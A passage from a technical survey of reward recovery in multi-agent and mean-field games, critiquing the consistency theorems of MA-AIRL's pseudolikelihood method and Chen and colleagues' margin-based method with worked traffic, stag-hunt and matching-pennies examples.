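Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 1 − 0.260c = 0.740, so c = 1 and b = 1.247. Without congestion costs, the subsidy would have raised the log-odds of choosing A by 1, bringing A's share to 86.4%. The difference between 86.4% and 83.0% shows how much drivers dislike crowding.

Because this difference is small, c is hard to estimate precisely. With 10,000 recorded drivers in each population, the standard error of c is about 0.18. If the city knew c, the standard error of b from one such population would be 0.03.

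The calculation is also sensitive to the assumption that the populations have the same reward. If road A's built-in appeal is 0.1 higher for the subsidised drivers, the estimate of c converges to about 0.65 instead of 1.

Singling out one reward also relies here on the assumption that the congestion cost is linear. Without it, we know only that A's advantage before the subsidy is 0.847 at a share of 70% and 0.587 at 83.0%, and many curves pass through these two points. A third population with a subsidy of 2 would test the assumption, since A's share should be 91.8% if the cost is linear.

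If the temperature is unknown, the city can use the third population to estimate it instead. Each population k with subsidy sₖ and share pₖ then gives

b + sₖ − c(2pₖ − 1) = τ log(pₖ/(1 − pₖ)).

The three shares in this example determine b, c and τ because the log-odds are not a linear function of the share. The subsidies fix the scale, so no norm is needed. Even rounding the shares to three decimals visibly changes the solution, to roughly c = 1.07 and τ = 0.98.

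Three populations are not always enough. Suppose b = 0 and the subsidies are −1, 0 and 1. The unsubsidised drivers split evenly, which shows only that b = 0. The shares in the other two populations add up to 1, so they give the same equation for c and τ, and the city cannot separate the cost of congestion from the temperature.

### Predictions that do not require a unique reward

An observer may care more about a particular prediction than about the reward itself. The data identify that prediction if it is the same for every reward in the feasible set.

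In the two-road example, one population is enough to predict how a single driver would respond to a private subsidy of 1 on road A. The driver's choice does not affect the population share, so congestion stays the same and the log-odds of taking A rise from 0.847 to 1.847, which gives a probability of 86.4% for any value of c. If everyone receives the subsidy, congestion changes and the response depends on c.

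When a prediction is not identified, the feasible set can still limit it. Suppose the city knows that c is between 0 and 10 and plans a toll of 1 on road A for everyone. The share on A would fall from 70% to somewhere between 46% and 66%.

For a single agent with a known temperature, shaping does not prevent predicting how the agent will respond to a known addition to the reward, such as a toll. Any two feasible rewards differ by v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′), and adding the same toll to both leaves this difference unchanged, so they still produce the same policy if the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same. If the city reroutes a road, the transition probabilities change and the two rewards may predict different policies. Cao and colleagues identify the reward itself because of such changes, citing the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people's decision rules change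 when policy does.

The argument for tolls does not carry over to games in general. A toll can change the other agents' policies, which changes the payoffs an agent expects and the transitions it faces. Rewards that agreed at the original equilibrium may no longer agree.

Some features of the reward cannot be identified but also do not affect the agent's choices. A driver's enjoyment of sunny weather is an example in any environment where nobody controls the weather. More generally, Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which data from several agents are enough to train an optimal agent for a new environment, even when the data do not identify the reward.

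Play is easiest to predict when the game is unchanged. In a simulation where the rank condition failed, the payoffs Liao and colleagues estimated did not converge to the true ones, but the equilibrium computed from them converged to the true equilibrium. In matching pennies, the observer can even predict that both players will still choose heads half the time if the stake doubles. But the observer cannot predict how they will play if the row player gets a known bonus of 1 when both show heads, because that play depends on the original stake. At temperature 1, the column player would then choose heads 39% of the time if the original stake was 1 and 43% if it was 2, so recording play after the change would reveal the stake.

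## The pseudolikelihood theorem for games with a few agents

Even when an equilibrium determines the reward, the observer needs an estimator that converges to that reward. Yu and colleagues made the first consistency claim in multi-agent reward learning in 2019, when they proposed such an estimator for Markov games in which each agent has its own reward. They wanted to choose the rewards that make the demonstrations most likely, which requires the joint distribution of the agents' actions as a function of the rewards. An ordinary noisy equilibrium defines that distribution only implicitly, through equations that all the agents' policies must satisfy at once, so they built their theorem on a new equilibrium concept.

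### An equilibrium reached by taking turns

In a game with one step and no state, suppose each agent starts with an arbitrary action and the agents then take turns to choose again. When agent i's turn comes, it looks at the others' current actions a₋ᵢ and picks its own action by the logit rule

πᵢ(aᵢ | a₋ᵢ) = exp(rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)) / Σ exp(rᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)),

where the sum runs over agent i's actions aᵢ′ and the temperature is 1. After many rounds, the probability of each joint action settles at a value that does not depend on the starting point. Yu and colleagues call this long-run joint distribution a logistic stochastic best response equilibrium. A plainer name is turn-taking equilibrium.

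In an ordinary noisy equilibrium, each agent averages over what the others might do, and the agents choose independently. In a turn-taking equilibrium, each agent reacts to what the others are doing, so their actions are correlated. A stag hunt at temperature 1 shows the difference. Each hunter's payoff is 4 if both choose the stag, 3 for choosing the hare, and 0 for choosing the stag alone. In the ordinary noisy equilibrium, each hunter chooses the stag 6% of the time, so both choose it in only 0.4% of plays. In the turn-taking equilibrium, both choose the stag 11% of the time, both choose the hare 81% of the time, and each of the two mismatched outcomes has probability 4%.

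For a Markov game, Yu and colleagues work backwards from the last step. In every state at that step, the agents take turns choosing actions based on their rewards. At earlier steps, the agents instead use the expected return Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) under the policies already computed for the later steps.

In *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics* (2010), Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues had already proposed the same kind of long-run distribution as a solution concept for one-shot games, partly because every game has exactly one. In their version, a randomly chosen player moves at each step. Bergerson's survey *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) later listed the turn-taking equilibrium among the generalisations of Nash equilibrium that are better suited to modelling human behaviour.

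Yu and colleagues let the agents move in a fixed order, which can affect the result. Dependency networks use the same procedure to combine separately estimated conditional probabilities into one joint distribution. In *Dependency Networks for Collaborative Filtering and Data Visualization*, Heckerman, Chickering and colleagues (2013) record the variables at the end of each full round and warn that the joint distribution can depend on the order of the updates. In their example, Y influences X but X does not influence Y. Updating X before Y makes the recorded pair independent, while updating Y before X can make it dependent.

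### From joint likelihood to pseudolikelihood

The long-run distribution has no general formula, so the observer must find it by solving a system of linear equations with one unknown for each joint action. With ten agents and five actions each, the system would have 9,765,625 unknowns, and the observer would have to solve it again for every state and candidate reward.

This is feasible in small games. Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games*, maximise the joint likelihood directly for two players with two actions each, although their players choose again simultaneously instead of taking turns. Yu and colleagues wanted a method for large games, so they replaced the joint probability of each action profile with the product

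π₁(a₁ | a₋₁) × π₂(a₂ | a₋₂) × … × π_N(a_N | a₋N).

The statistician Julian Besag introduced this product, the pseudolikelihood, in the 1970s for spatial data, where the value at one site depends on its neighbours. Each factor requires a sum over only one agent's actions, so the example with ten agents needs 50 terms.

Physicists use the same method for the Ising model, in which each of many spins points up or down and influences the others. *Inverse statistical problems* (2017) notes that the method recovers the parameters exactly in the limit of infinite data if the influence between any two spins is the same in both directions. *Inverse Ising inference using all the data* (2011) explains that this is because the derivative of the log-pseudolikelihood is zero at the true parameters when ensemble averages replace sample averages. In that model, the factors of the pseudolikelihood are conditional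 probabilities of the distribution that generated the data.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 2 of Yu and colleagues assumes that the demonstrations are independent draws from the turn-taking equilibrium of some unknown rewards, and that each logit rule is differentiable in its parameter ωᵢ. Then, with probability tending to one as M → ∞, the derivative of the log-pseudolikelihood is claimed to have a root that tends to the maximiser of the expected joint log-likelihood. Even if this is true, it implies only that some root converges, not that the estimate an algorithm returns does.

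The appendix gives the proof for one-step games and says that induction extends it to Markov games. It goes as follows.

1. Insert the logit rule into the average log-pseudolikelihood. With Zᵢ for the denominator of agent i's rule, this gives

   ℓ(ω) = (1/M) Σₘ Σᵢ [rᵢ(aᵐ; ωᵢ) − log Zᵢ(a₋ᵢᵐ; ωᵢ)],

   where aᵐ is the joint action in demonstration m.

2. Group identical demonstrations. If p̂(a) is the fraction of demonstrations with joint action a, then

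   ℓ(ω) = Σᵢ Σₐ p̂(a) rᵢ(a; ωᵢ) − Σᵢ Σ p̂(a₋ᵢ) log Zᵢ(a₋ᵢ; ωᵢ),

   where the last inner sum runs over the others' actions a₋ᵢ.

3. Differentiate. The derivative of log Zᵢ is the average of ∂rᵢ/∂ωᵢ over agent i's actions, weighted by the logit rule.

4. Let M grow, so that p̂(a) converges to the true probability p(a; ω∗).

5. Write p(a; ω∗) as p(a₋ᵢ; ω∗) p(aᵢ | a₋ᵢ; ω∗) and collect terms. The limiting derivative is

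   Σᵢ Σ p(a₋ᵢ; ω∗) Σ [p(aᵢ | a₋ᵢ; ω∗) − πᵢ(aᵢ | a₋ᵢ; ωᵢ)] ∂rᵢ/∂ωᵢ,

   where the sums after Σᵢ run over a₋ᵢ and then over aᵢ.

6. Set ω = ω∗ and conclude that the derivative is zero.

Steps 1 to 5 are correct, since they use only algebra and the law of large numbers. Step 6 needs the bracket to vanish at ω∗, or at least to cancel in the sum. The first term in the bracket is the probability of aᵢ given the others' actions in the long-run distribution, and the second is the rule that agent i used on its turn. The proof assumes that these are equal but doesn't show it.

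The same substitution occurs in Theorem 1 of the paper. The theorem is about the conditional distributions obtained from the equilibrium, but its proof derives the logit rules used to produce the equilibrium.

The proof has a smaller gap after step 6. A zero of the limiting derivative does not guarantee a nearby zero of the finite-sample derivative. A standard argument shows that one exists if ω∗ is an isolated maximum of the limiting objective, but the theorem does not assume this.

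### When the logit rules fit together

Statisticians call a set of conditional distributions compatible if they all come from one joint distribution. In that case the turn-taking procedure is ordinary Gibbs sampling, a standard way to sample from a joint distribution, and the long-run conditionals equal the logit rules. Yu and colleagues note that this happens when all agents share one reward r. The long-run probability of a joint action a is then proportional to exp(r(a)).

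The argument also covers potential games, in which a single function Φ changes by exactly as much as an agent's reward whenever that agent alone changes its action. Auletta and colleagues show that the long-run distribution in these games is proportional to exp(Φ(a)) at temperature 1. According to *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011), the probabilities with which agents get to move do not affect this distribution.

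Only potential games have compatible rules. If agent i's rule is a conditional of some joint distribution p, then rᵢ(a) equals log p(a) plus a term that depends only on the others' actions. Changing aᵢ therefore changes rᵢ and log p by the same amount, which makes log p a potential.

Pseudolikelihood works in the stag hunt, which is a potential game. In the turn-taking equilibrium, a hunter whose partner has chosen the stag also chooses it with probability 0.110/(0.110 + 0.040), or about 73%. The log-odds are 1, which is the stag's true advantage over the hare, 4 − 3. If the partner has chosen the hare, the probability of choosing the stag is 4.7% and the log-odds are −3, again the true difference. With enough demonstrations, the observer recovers both differences.

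### Matching pennies

In a competitive game the rules are usually incompatible, and the estimate can then be badly wrong. The calculation below, which is not a published result, shows this for matching pennies.

Player 1 wants the coins to match and has stake θ₁, while player 2 wants them to differ and has a separate stake θ₂. Both true stakes are 1. On its turn, player 1 gains 2 by matching the other coin instead of mismatching it, so it matches with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.881. Player 2 matches with probability 0.119.

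Suppose player 1 moves first and player 2 second in every round, and each demonstration records the coins at the end of a round. Player 2 has just moved, so the coins match with probability 0.119 whatever happened before. By symmetry, each coin shows heads half the time.

The observer now fits player 1's rule to these data. Given player 2's coin, player 1's coin matches it with probability 0.119. The fitted stake must therefore satisfy

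1/(1 + exp(−2θ̂₁)) → 0.119,

so θ̂₁ tends to −1 instead of +1. The log-pseudolikelihood is strictly concave in θ₁, so there is no other root to choose. Player 2's estimated stake tends to the correct value, 1. Taken together, the estimates describe two players who both want their coins to differ.

In step 6 of the proof, the bracket for a match by player 1 is 0.119 − 0.881 = −0.762 at the true stakes, far from zero. The size and direction of the error depend on who moved last:

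| Turn order and moment of recording | Probability of a match | Limit of θ̂₁ | Limit of θ̂₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, after player 2's turn | 0.119 | −1 | 1 |
| Fixed order, after player 1's turn | 0.881 | 1 | −1 |
| Random order | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Auletta and colleagues derive the long-run distribution for random order and find that all four outcomes are equally likely. An observer who fits the rules to such data will conclude that neither player cares about the outcome.

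### The maximiser of the joint likelihood

The theorem compares the root with the maximiser of the joint likelihood, which need not be the true reward. When player 2 moves last in matching pennies, the probability of the recorded coins depends only on θ₂, so every value of θ₁, including the estimate of −1, gives the same joint likelihood. The theorem's conclusion therefore holds here, although its proof does not, and player 1's estimated stake still has the wrong sign.

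This ambiguity exists in every one-shot game if the rewards are unrestricted. Let p be any turn-taking equilibrium. If every agent has the reward log p(a), the logit rules are the conditionals of p, so turn-taking produces p again. The observer therefore can't rule out that the agents share a single reward, even if they are opponents. With a flexible reward model, pseudolikelihood selects this shared reward, up to terms that do not affect an agent's choices.

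Restricting the rewards can remove the ambiguity, but the theorem's conclusion may fail then too. Suppose the observer knows that matching pennies is zero-sum and fits one stake θ to both players. When the coins match, the pseudolikelihood multiplies the two players' probabilities of matching. When they differ, it multiplies their probabilities of differing, which gives the same product. This product is largest at θ = 0, so the estimate is 0 for every data set. The estimate from the joint likelihood, with player 2 moving last, would converge to the true stake of 1.

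The conclusion can also fail when each player has a separate parameter, as in the theorem. If the payoffs for two heads are doubled, the rest of the game is unchanged, and player 2 moves last, then player 1's pseudolikelihood estimate tends to −1.01. With player 2's stake at its true value of 1, the joint likelihood is highest when player 1's stake is 1, about 0.05 or about −1.14, and the estimate approaches none of these values.

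A different estimator can succeed where pseudolikelihood fails. An Ising model in which two spins influence each other unequally is a turn-taking game with two actions per agent and no potential. Dettmer, Nguyen and Berg (2016), in *Network inference in the non-equilibrium steady state*, recover its parameters from independent samples by matching the average of each spin and the correlations among pairs and triples of spins.

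Their method requires each agent's incentives to be a sum of pairwise influences, and it requires enough agents. Four spins are too few, because they have 16 parameters and the data supply only 15 independent frequencies. The method also needs a lot of data. *Inferring the parameters of a Markov process from snapshots of the steady state* (2017) reports that matching the accuracy achieved in the symmetric case takes at least 10⁸ independent samples. Both papers add that recovery is much easier from a time series, which shows how each spin responds to the others.

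### Agents who choose independently

Demonstrations from a Nash equilibrium or an ordinary noisy equilibrium cause a different problem. In each state the agents choose independently, so another agent's action carries no information about agent i's. In a one-shot game, a flexible reward model will then converge to

rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − rᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) = log(πᵢ(aᵢ)/πᵢ(aᵢ′))

for every a₋ᵢ, where πᵢ(aᵢ) is the agent's observed policy. The right side does not involve a₋ᵢ. Whatever the true game, the fitted reward implies that agent i's preferences among its actions do not depend on what the others do.

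For example, fitting a reward by pseudolikelihood to the ordinary noisy equilibrium of the stag hunt makes the hare worth 2.76 more than the stag, whatever the partner does. If one hunter now commits to the stag, the other will join in 73% of the time under the true reward, but only 6% of the time under the fitted reward.

For a noisy equilibrium, the fitted reward reproduces the observed play, so it belongs to the feasible set. But of the rewards in that set, the method picks one with no strategic interaction. If the observer restricts the reward to a few parameters, the allowed rewards may include none of this form, and the estimate will then be a compromise that may not reproduce the equilibrium.

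### Incompatible rules and large data sets

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the logit rules may be incompatible. They argue, citing the literature on dependency networks, that when the conditionals are learned from a large enough data set, the conditionals of the long-run distribution are nearly the same as those used in the procedure.

The results in that literature apply when a single joint distribution generates the data and a separate model estimates each of its conditionals. Sampling error makes the estimates slightly incompatible, and more data removes the error. *GSNs* (2015) states that the long-run distribution is a consistent estimator of the true joint distribution if the conditionals are consistent estimators of the true conditionals. In a game, however, the agents' rewards determine the rules before anyone records a demonstration, so incompatible rules remain incompatible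 for every M.

Takabatake and Akaho (2026), in *Reconsidering Dependency Networks from an Information Geometry Perspective*, show how to measure the difference. For random update order, they prove that if the rules are close to the conditionals of a target distribution, the conditionals of the long-run distribution are too. Their bound is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between distributions, from the target's conditionals to the rules. In an experiment with 12 binary variables, with the distribution of the training data as the target, the bound fell from 0.16 to 0.0074 as the number of samples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. In matching pennies with stakes of 1, the bound is at least 0.43 for every target, and recording more plays cannot lower it.

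Near-compatibility would not guarantee consistency. Suppose both stakes in matching pennies are 0.05. Player 1 then matches with probability 0.525 and player 2 with probability 0.475, so the rules almost agree. If player 2 moves last, player 1's estimated stake still tends to −0.05. This estimate has the wrong sign, although its absolute error is small because the stake is small.

Takabatake and Akaho also criticise the older argument that small errors in the conditionals cause only small errors in the joint distribution. A slight change in the probabilities of moving between states can greatly change how much time a process spends in each state in the long run. Their convergence theorem avoids this problem, but it requires the estimated conditionals to approach those of one true distribution in which every outcome has positive probability.

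### What the algorithm fits

The practical algorithm, called MA-AIRL, does not maximise the pseudolikelihood directly. It trains a classifier for each agent to distinguish the demonstrations from the behaviour of artificial agents, and it trains the artificial agents to fool the classifier. The classifier for agent i has the form

Dᵢ = exp(fᵢ(s, a)) / (exp(fᵢ(s, a)) + qᵢ(aᵢ | s)),

where fᵢ is a learned function from which the algorithm extracts the reward, and qᵢ is the artificial agent's policy. To reduce the ambiguity from shaping, Yu and colleagues split fᵢ into a reward estimate and a potential term.

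If the artificial agents reproduce the demonstrations perfectly, the best classifier can do no better than chance, so Dᵢ = 1/2 and fᵢ(s, a) = log qᵢ(aᵢ | s). This depends on the state and on agent i's own action, but not on the other agents' actions. In the published listing of the algorithm, the reward estimator takes only s and aᵢ as inputs, so it cannot represent a stag hunter's payoffs, however many demonstrations it receives. It can still represent interactions that work through the state, such as a preference for keeping away from another agent's current position.

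### Experiments

Yu and colleagues test the algorithm on three simulated tasks with simple agents. In cooperative navigation, three agents try to reach three landmarks. In cooperative communication, a speaker guides a listener to a landmark. In competitive keep-away, one agent heads for a target while an adversary tries to work out which target the agent is heading for and block its way. The experts learned from the true rewards by a policy-gradient method, which adjusts a policy step by step to raise its return. Each task's data consisted of 200 episodes of 50 time steps.

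The table gives the correlations between the learned and true rewards, computed across trajectories. Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, and Spearman correlation compares only the rankings. MA-GAIL is an earlier imitation method, and Yu and colleagues use its classifier's output as the reward signal.

| Task | Pearson, MA-GAIL | Pearson, MA-AIRL | Spearman, MA-GAIL | Spearman, MA-AIRL |
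|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | 0.556 | 0.882 | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Cooperative communication | 0.612 | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.936 |
| Competitive keep-away (average) | 0.445 | 0.694 | 0.538 | 0.721 |

The learned policies also performed well. In cooperative navigation, the experts' average return was −43.2, compared with −47.5 for MA-AIRL, −52.8 for MA-GAIL and −391.3 for random play.

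These are good results for a practical method, but MA-GAIL is a weak baseline for reward recovery. In theory, its classifier eventually gives the same output for every input. In cooperative navigation, the correlation between MA-GAIL's classifier output and the true reward fell as training continued, while MA-AIRL's correlation stayed high.

The experiments provide little evidence of consistency because they use a single sample size. A test of the theorem would increase M and check whether the error approaches zero. Correlation would be a poor measure of that error, since it is unaffected by the scale of the reward. The algorithm also penalises large reward parameters, which will continue to bias the estimate unless the penalty weakens as M grows.

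The data also do not come from the equilibrium that the theorem assumes, because policy-gradient training does not make agents take turns until their joint behaviour settles. Yu and colleagues train the artificial agents by the same method as the experts. The artificial agents choose independently, since their policies depend only on the state, so the experts probably do too.

The correlations are lower in keep-away, where the agents' rewards conflict, than in the two cooperative tasks, where shared rewards make the logit rules compatible. We would expect this if incompatibility were harming the estimates, but the tasks also differ in many other ways. The results within keep-away are mixed too, since the adversary's learned reward has a higher Spearman correlation with the true reward than its opponent's does (0.907 versus 0.534) but a lower Pearson correlation (0.667 versus 0.720). An experiment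 could isolate the effect of incompatibility by drawing demonstrations from an exact turn-taking equilibrium in a small game and varying only how far the rewards conflict.

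## The margin-based theorem for mean-field games

In a mean-field game, a single agent cannot change the population distribution. An observer can therefore hold the population fixed and test whether the demonstrated policy was the best one available to an individual. Chen and colleagues (2022) based a reward recovery method on this test and gave a theorem about the method's consistency.

### The objective

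The method scores a candidate parameter ω by

L(ω) = (1/M) Σⱼ Σₜ γᵗ r_ω(sₜʲ, aₜʲ, μ̂ₜ) − max_π J(μ̂, π; ω).

The first term is the average return of the recorded agents under the candidate reward. In the second term, J(μ̂, π; ω) is the expected return of one agent who follows π while the population follows the estimated distribution μ̂. The score is the demonstrated return minus the best attainable return. Backward induction finds the maximum by choosing the best actions at the last step and working back to the first. Scoring each candidate reward requires solving a single-agent problem instead of computing a whole equilibrium.

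If the observer knew μ and the demonstrated policy exactly, L could not exceed zero, because the maximum is over all policies, including the demonstrated one. L would equal zero exactly when the demonstrated policy is a best response. The population condition holds for any reward, so the feasible set would be exactly the solutions of L(ω) = 0.

*Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2024) classes this as a maximum-margin approach, which looks for a reward under which the demonstrated policy beats the alternatives. Here the margin is at best zero. Requiring a positive margin would exclude the zero reward, but could also exclude the true one. In the Nash version of the two-road example, a driver who always takes road A earns exactly as much as one who takes it 70% of the time, so the margin under the true reward is zero.

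### What Theorem 1 proves

Theorem 1 states that if the trajectories are independent and come from a mean-field Nash equilibrium of the reward with parameter ω∗, then with probability one as M → ∞, the equation L(ω) = 0 has a root equal to ω∗. The proof has three steps.

1. By the law of large numbers, μ̂ = μ in the limit.
2. L(ω) = 0 therefore holds if and only if the demonstrated behaviour is an equilibrium under ω.
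3. The demonstrated behaviour is an equilibrium under ω∗, so ω∗ is a root.

The equality in step 1 should be convergence, and step 2 also needs the average demonstrated return to converge. Both problems are easy to fix with finitely many states and actions and a continuous reward and transition function. Even so, ω∗ is usually not a root for any finite M. Suppose the true values in the two-road example are b = 2 and c = 5, and 71% of the recorded drivers take road A instead of 70%. Road A then looks worse by 0.1 under the true reward, and L(ω∗) = −0.071. L(ω∗) tends to zero as M grows.

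Step 3 is a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues say the theorem shows that the maximiser of L is an asymptotically consistent estimator of the true parameter, which requires the maximiser to approach ω∗. But the proof shows only that ω∗ is one of the roots, which would also be true if L were zero for every ω.

Every other member of the feasible set is also a root. If the class contains the zero reward, that reward is a root for every data set, since all policies earn zero under it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards may solve their problem, and they seek only one because any feasible reward can explain the demonstrations. That is a reasonable goal for explaining behaviour, but a method that may return any feasible reward is not consistent for ω∗.

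In *On Imitation in Mean-field Games*, Ramponi, Kolev and colleagues (2023) object instead that the method has no guarantee for the policy it recovers, because it relies on an estimate of the population distribution. More demonstrations reduce the estimation error but do not shrink the feasible set.

### Maximisers in the two-road example

With an observed share p̂ on road A, A's estimated advantage is a = b − c(2p̂ − 1). The objective works out as

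L = −(1 − p̂)a if a ≥ 0, and L = p̂a if a < 0.

If A looks better, the share 1 − p̂ of drivers who took B each lost a, and if B looks better, the drivers on A lost. The maximum is zero, and as long as the sample includes drivers on both roads, L reaches it exactly on the line

b = c(2p̂ − 1).

This is true at every M. As M grows, the line converges to b = 0.4c, but the objective has the same value at every point on it. The algorithm's starting point and step sizes determine which point it reaches. These points imply different effects for a toll of one unit on road A, which would leave 45% of drivers there if c = 2, 60% if c = 5 and 65% if c = 10.

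The result is worse if the drivers choose again the next day. Suppose the equilibrium share is 70% on both days, but the observed shares are 72% and 69%. Ignoring discounting, L is now the sum of two terms like the one above. L is zero only if b = 0.44c and b = 0.38c, which means b = c = 0. The zero reward scores 0 and the true reward scores −0.175. Unless the two observed shares are equal, the zero reward is the only maximiser, however many drivers the city records.

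### Fixing the scale

The zero reward wins because of how the objective scales. If the reward is linear in ω, doubling ω doubles both the demonstrated return and the best attainable return, so L(kω) = kL(ω) for every k > 0. There are three possibilities:

- If L is negative for every non-zero ω, the maximiser is zero.
- If L is positive for some ω, multiplying that ω by ever larger numbers raises L without limit, and there is no maximiser.
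- If the highest value among non-zero parameters is exactly zero, the maximisers include a whole ray from zero outwards.

L can be positive in a finite sample because the recorded agents may have been lucky. Suppose each driver independently finds a parking space with probability 1/2 and receives θ ≥ 0 for finding one. If 53 of 100 drivers find a space, L = 0.03θ and the estimate is infinite, but if only 47 do, L = −0.03θ and the estimate is zero.

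The observer can avoid both outcomes by fixing the scale, for example by requiring b² + c² = 1. With the two days of data above, the estimate then has b = 0.44c, and the ratio b/c converges to the true 0.4. But the observer must also require c ≥ 0. Otherwise −ω∗ is also feasible, because drivers who are indifferent between the roads remain indifferent when every reward changes sign.

Fixing the scale recovers the ratio of b to c, but not their sizes. At b = 0.4c, the requirement gives b = 0.37 and c = 0.93. With these values, the predicted share on road A after a one-unit toll is 16%, but the true share is 60% if c = 5. Observing more Nash play from this equilibrium cannot correct the error.

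### A corrected theorem

The standard consistency theorem shows what Theorem 1 would need. Suppose states and actions are finite, the transition probabilities are known, and demonstrations are independent. Suppose also that

1. the class Ω is compact and has a fixed scale, so that it excludes the zero reward;
2. the reward is jointly continuous in ω and μ, and the transition probabilities are continuous at the true μ;
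3. ω∗ is in Ω, and no other member of Ω makes the observed behaviour an equilibrium.

Then the maximiser of L over Ω converges to ω∗ with probability one.

By the third condition, the limit of L is zero at ω∗ and negative everywhere else in Ω, so it has a unique maximum. The best attainable return is the highest of the returns of finitely many deterministic policies. Each of these returns is continuous in ω and μ, and Ω is compact, so L converges uniformly.

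Fixing the scale does not guarantee the third condition. In the investment game from Chen and colleagues' experiments, a firm's reward at each step is

0.3 · s/10 − 0.2 · (average quality) − 0.2 · (1 if the firm invests),

where s is its own quality. One firm among infinitely many cannot affect the average, so the middle term is the same for all its policies and cancels from L. Nash demonstrations therefore contain no information about the weight on average quality. If the observer treats all three weights as unknown and fixes their norm, the class still contains a reward that depends only on average quality, under which every policy is a best response.

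Lambrecht and Laurière (2026), in *Bayesian Learning of Parametric Mean Field Games with Common Noise*, extend identification to families of mean-field games and note that earlier work on these games had not considered it. Their framework assumes that all equilibria for a given parameter produce the same distribution of population behaviour. Without that assumption, the margin objective needs a stronger condition, because L is zero for any reward that has the observed behaviour as one of its equilibria, even if agents with that reward would usually reach a different one.

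### When the solution set converges

If several rewards in Ω are feasible, the maximiser of L approaches the feasible set but need not converge to any point in it. The set of maximisers is also a poor estimate of the whole feasible set. In the example with two days of driving and c between 0 and 10, the true feasible set is a line segment from (0, 0) to (4, 10), but the set of maximisers is almost always the single point (0, 0).

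A better estimate keeps every ω with L(ω) ≥ −κ, where the tolerance κ tends to zero more slowly than 1/√M. If L's sampling error is of order 1/√M throughout Ω, the estimate eventually contains the whole feasible set, and the shrinking tolerance removes everything else. Liao and colleagues use the same idea in their tolerance for noisy equilibria.

Exact Nash play adds another difficulty, which *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) analyses for two-player games. The feasible set can change abruptly when an action's probability falls to zero. If 99% of drivers take road A, the feasible set is the line b = 0.98c, but if all of them do, it is the whole region b ≥ c. With 99% on A, a sample of 100 drivers contains nobody on B about 37% of the time, and the observer then can't tell the two cases apart.

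Barbara and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no fixed number of samples guarantees an accurate estimate of the set for every possible equilibrium. If every action in use has probability at least π_min, and each player has n actions, the number of samples needed to reach error ε with probability 1 − δ is at least of order

log(1/δ)/log(1/(1 − π_min)) + (n + log(1/δ))/ε².

The first term comes from having to discover which actions the players use. If 1% of drivers take road B, for example, the city must record 299 drivers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one on that road. The second term comes from estimating the frequencies. For any fixed equilibrium of the two-road game, the estimated line or region still converges, since the sample eventually includes every road in use. But the city cannot know in advance how many drivers it will need to record.

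### The practical algorithm

Chen and colleagues maximise L by gradient ascent and represent the reward with a neural network. The best response can jump as ω changes, so it has no useful derivative. They replace it with the logit formula at temperature 1/β, which they call a Boltzmann policy, and use β = 1 in the experiments.

This changes the limit of the estimate. In the two-road example, the algorithm maximises

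(p̂ − q)a, where q = 1/(1 + exp(−βa)).

With β = 1 and p̂ = 0.7, the maximum is at a = 0.41. Nash drivers are indifferent between the roads, so the true advantage is zero. If the city knows that c = 5, its estimate of b tends to 2.41 instead of 2. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/β, but more demonstrations do not reduce it. The estimate would also be wrong for noisy drivers. At temperature 1, a 70% share implies an advantage of 0.85 and b = 2.85, but the algorithm would still return 2.41.

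The Boltzmann policy also breaks the exact scaling of the objective, so the zero reward is no longer a maximiser in this example. The observer's choice of β then sets the scale of the estimate, and the data cannot correct it.

Two further approximations reduce the amount of computation. The gradient at each step depends on the gradients at all later steps, so the algorithm computes gradients only a fixed number of steps ahead and uses values from the previous update for the rest. If the transition probabilities are unknown, it estimates expectations using a simulator. Theorem 1 does not cover any of these changes.

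### Why population-level inference is biased

Chen and colleagues developed their method as an alternative to the one in *Learning Deep Mean Field Games for Modeling Large Population Behavior* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2017), which models how social media users move between topics. Yang and colleagues convert the game into a decision problem for a single planner, so that single-agent inverse reinforcement learning applies. The planner's state is the population distribution, its action is the policy that everyone follows, and its reward is the population's average reward.

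Yang and colleagues present a proof that the planner's solution is an equilibrium of the game, but the proof wrongly keeps the value of being in each future state fixed while the planner changes everyone's policy. An individual takes these values as given because they take the future population as given. When the planner changes everyone's policy, the future population changes, and so do the values. A planner who accounts for this finds a social optimum, the policy with the highest average reward when everyone follows it.

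In the two-road example, the average reward is highest at p = 1/2 + b/(4c). An observer who assumes that a 70% share is socially optimal therefore infers b = 0.8c, twice the true value of 0.4c. If c is known to be 5, the estimate of b tends to 4 instead of 2. The planner model still reproduces the observed share, but after a toll of one unit it predicts a 65% share on road A, compared with the true share of 60%.

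Chen and colleagues identified this bias, and Ramponi and colleagues agree. But Chen and colleagues also describe a social optimum as a particular Nash equilibrium, and state that a unique Nash equilibrium must be socially optimal. Both claims are wrong in general. For example, with b = 0.4c, the only Nash equilibrium has 70% of drivers on A, while the social optimum has 60%. Ramponi and colleagues note that an agent can gain by deviating from a social optimum.

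The margin method is therefore biased in the opposite direction when the demonstrations come from a social optimum that is not a Nash equilibrium. It would infer b = 0.2c, half the true value, from cooperative drivers who split 60 to 40. Chen and colleagues (2021) describe the margin method as unbiased whether or not the demonstrated equilibrium is socially optimal, but that holds only for social optima that are also Nash equilibria.

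### Experiments on five models

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on five small games with 100 agents, 50 time steps and a discount factor of 0.99. Besides the investment game and the game in which agents move left or right, there were three others:

- In malware spread, an agent's infection worsens unless it pays to reset it, and infection costs more when the average level is high.
- In virus infection, agents choose between going out and social distancing.
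- In rock-paper-scissors, payoffs depend on the shares of the population playing each move.

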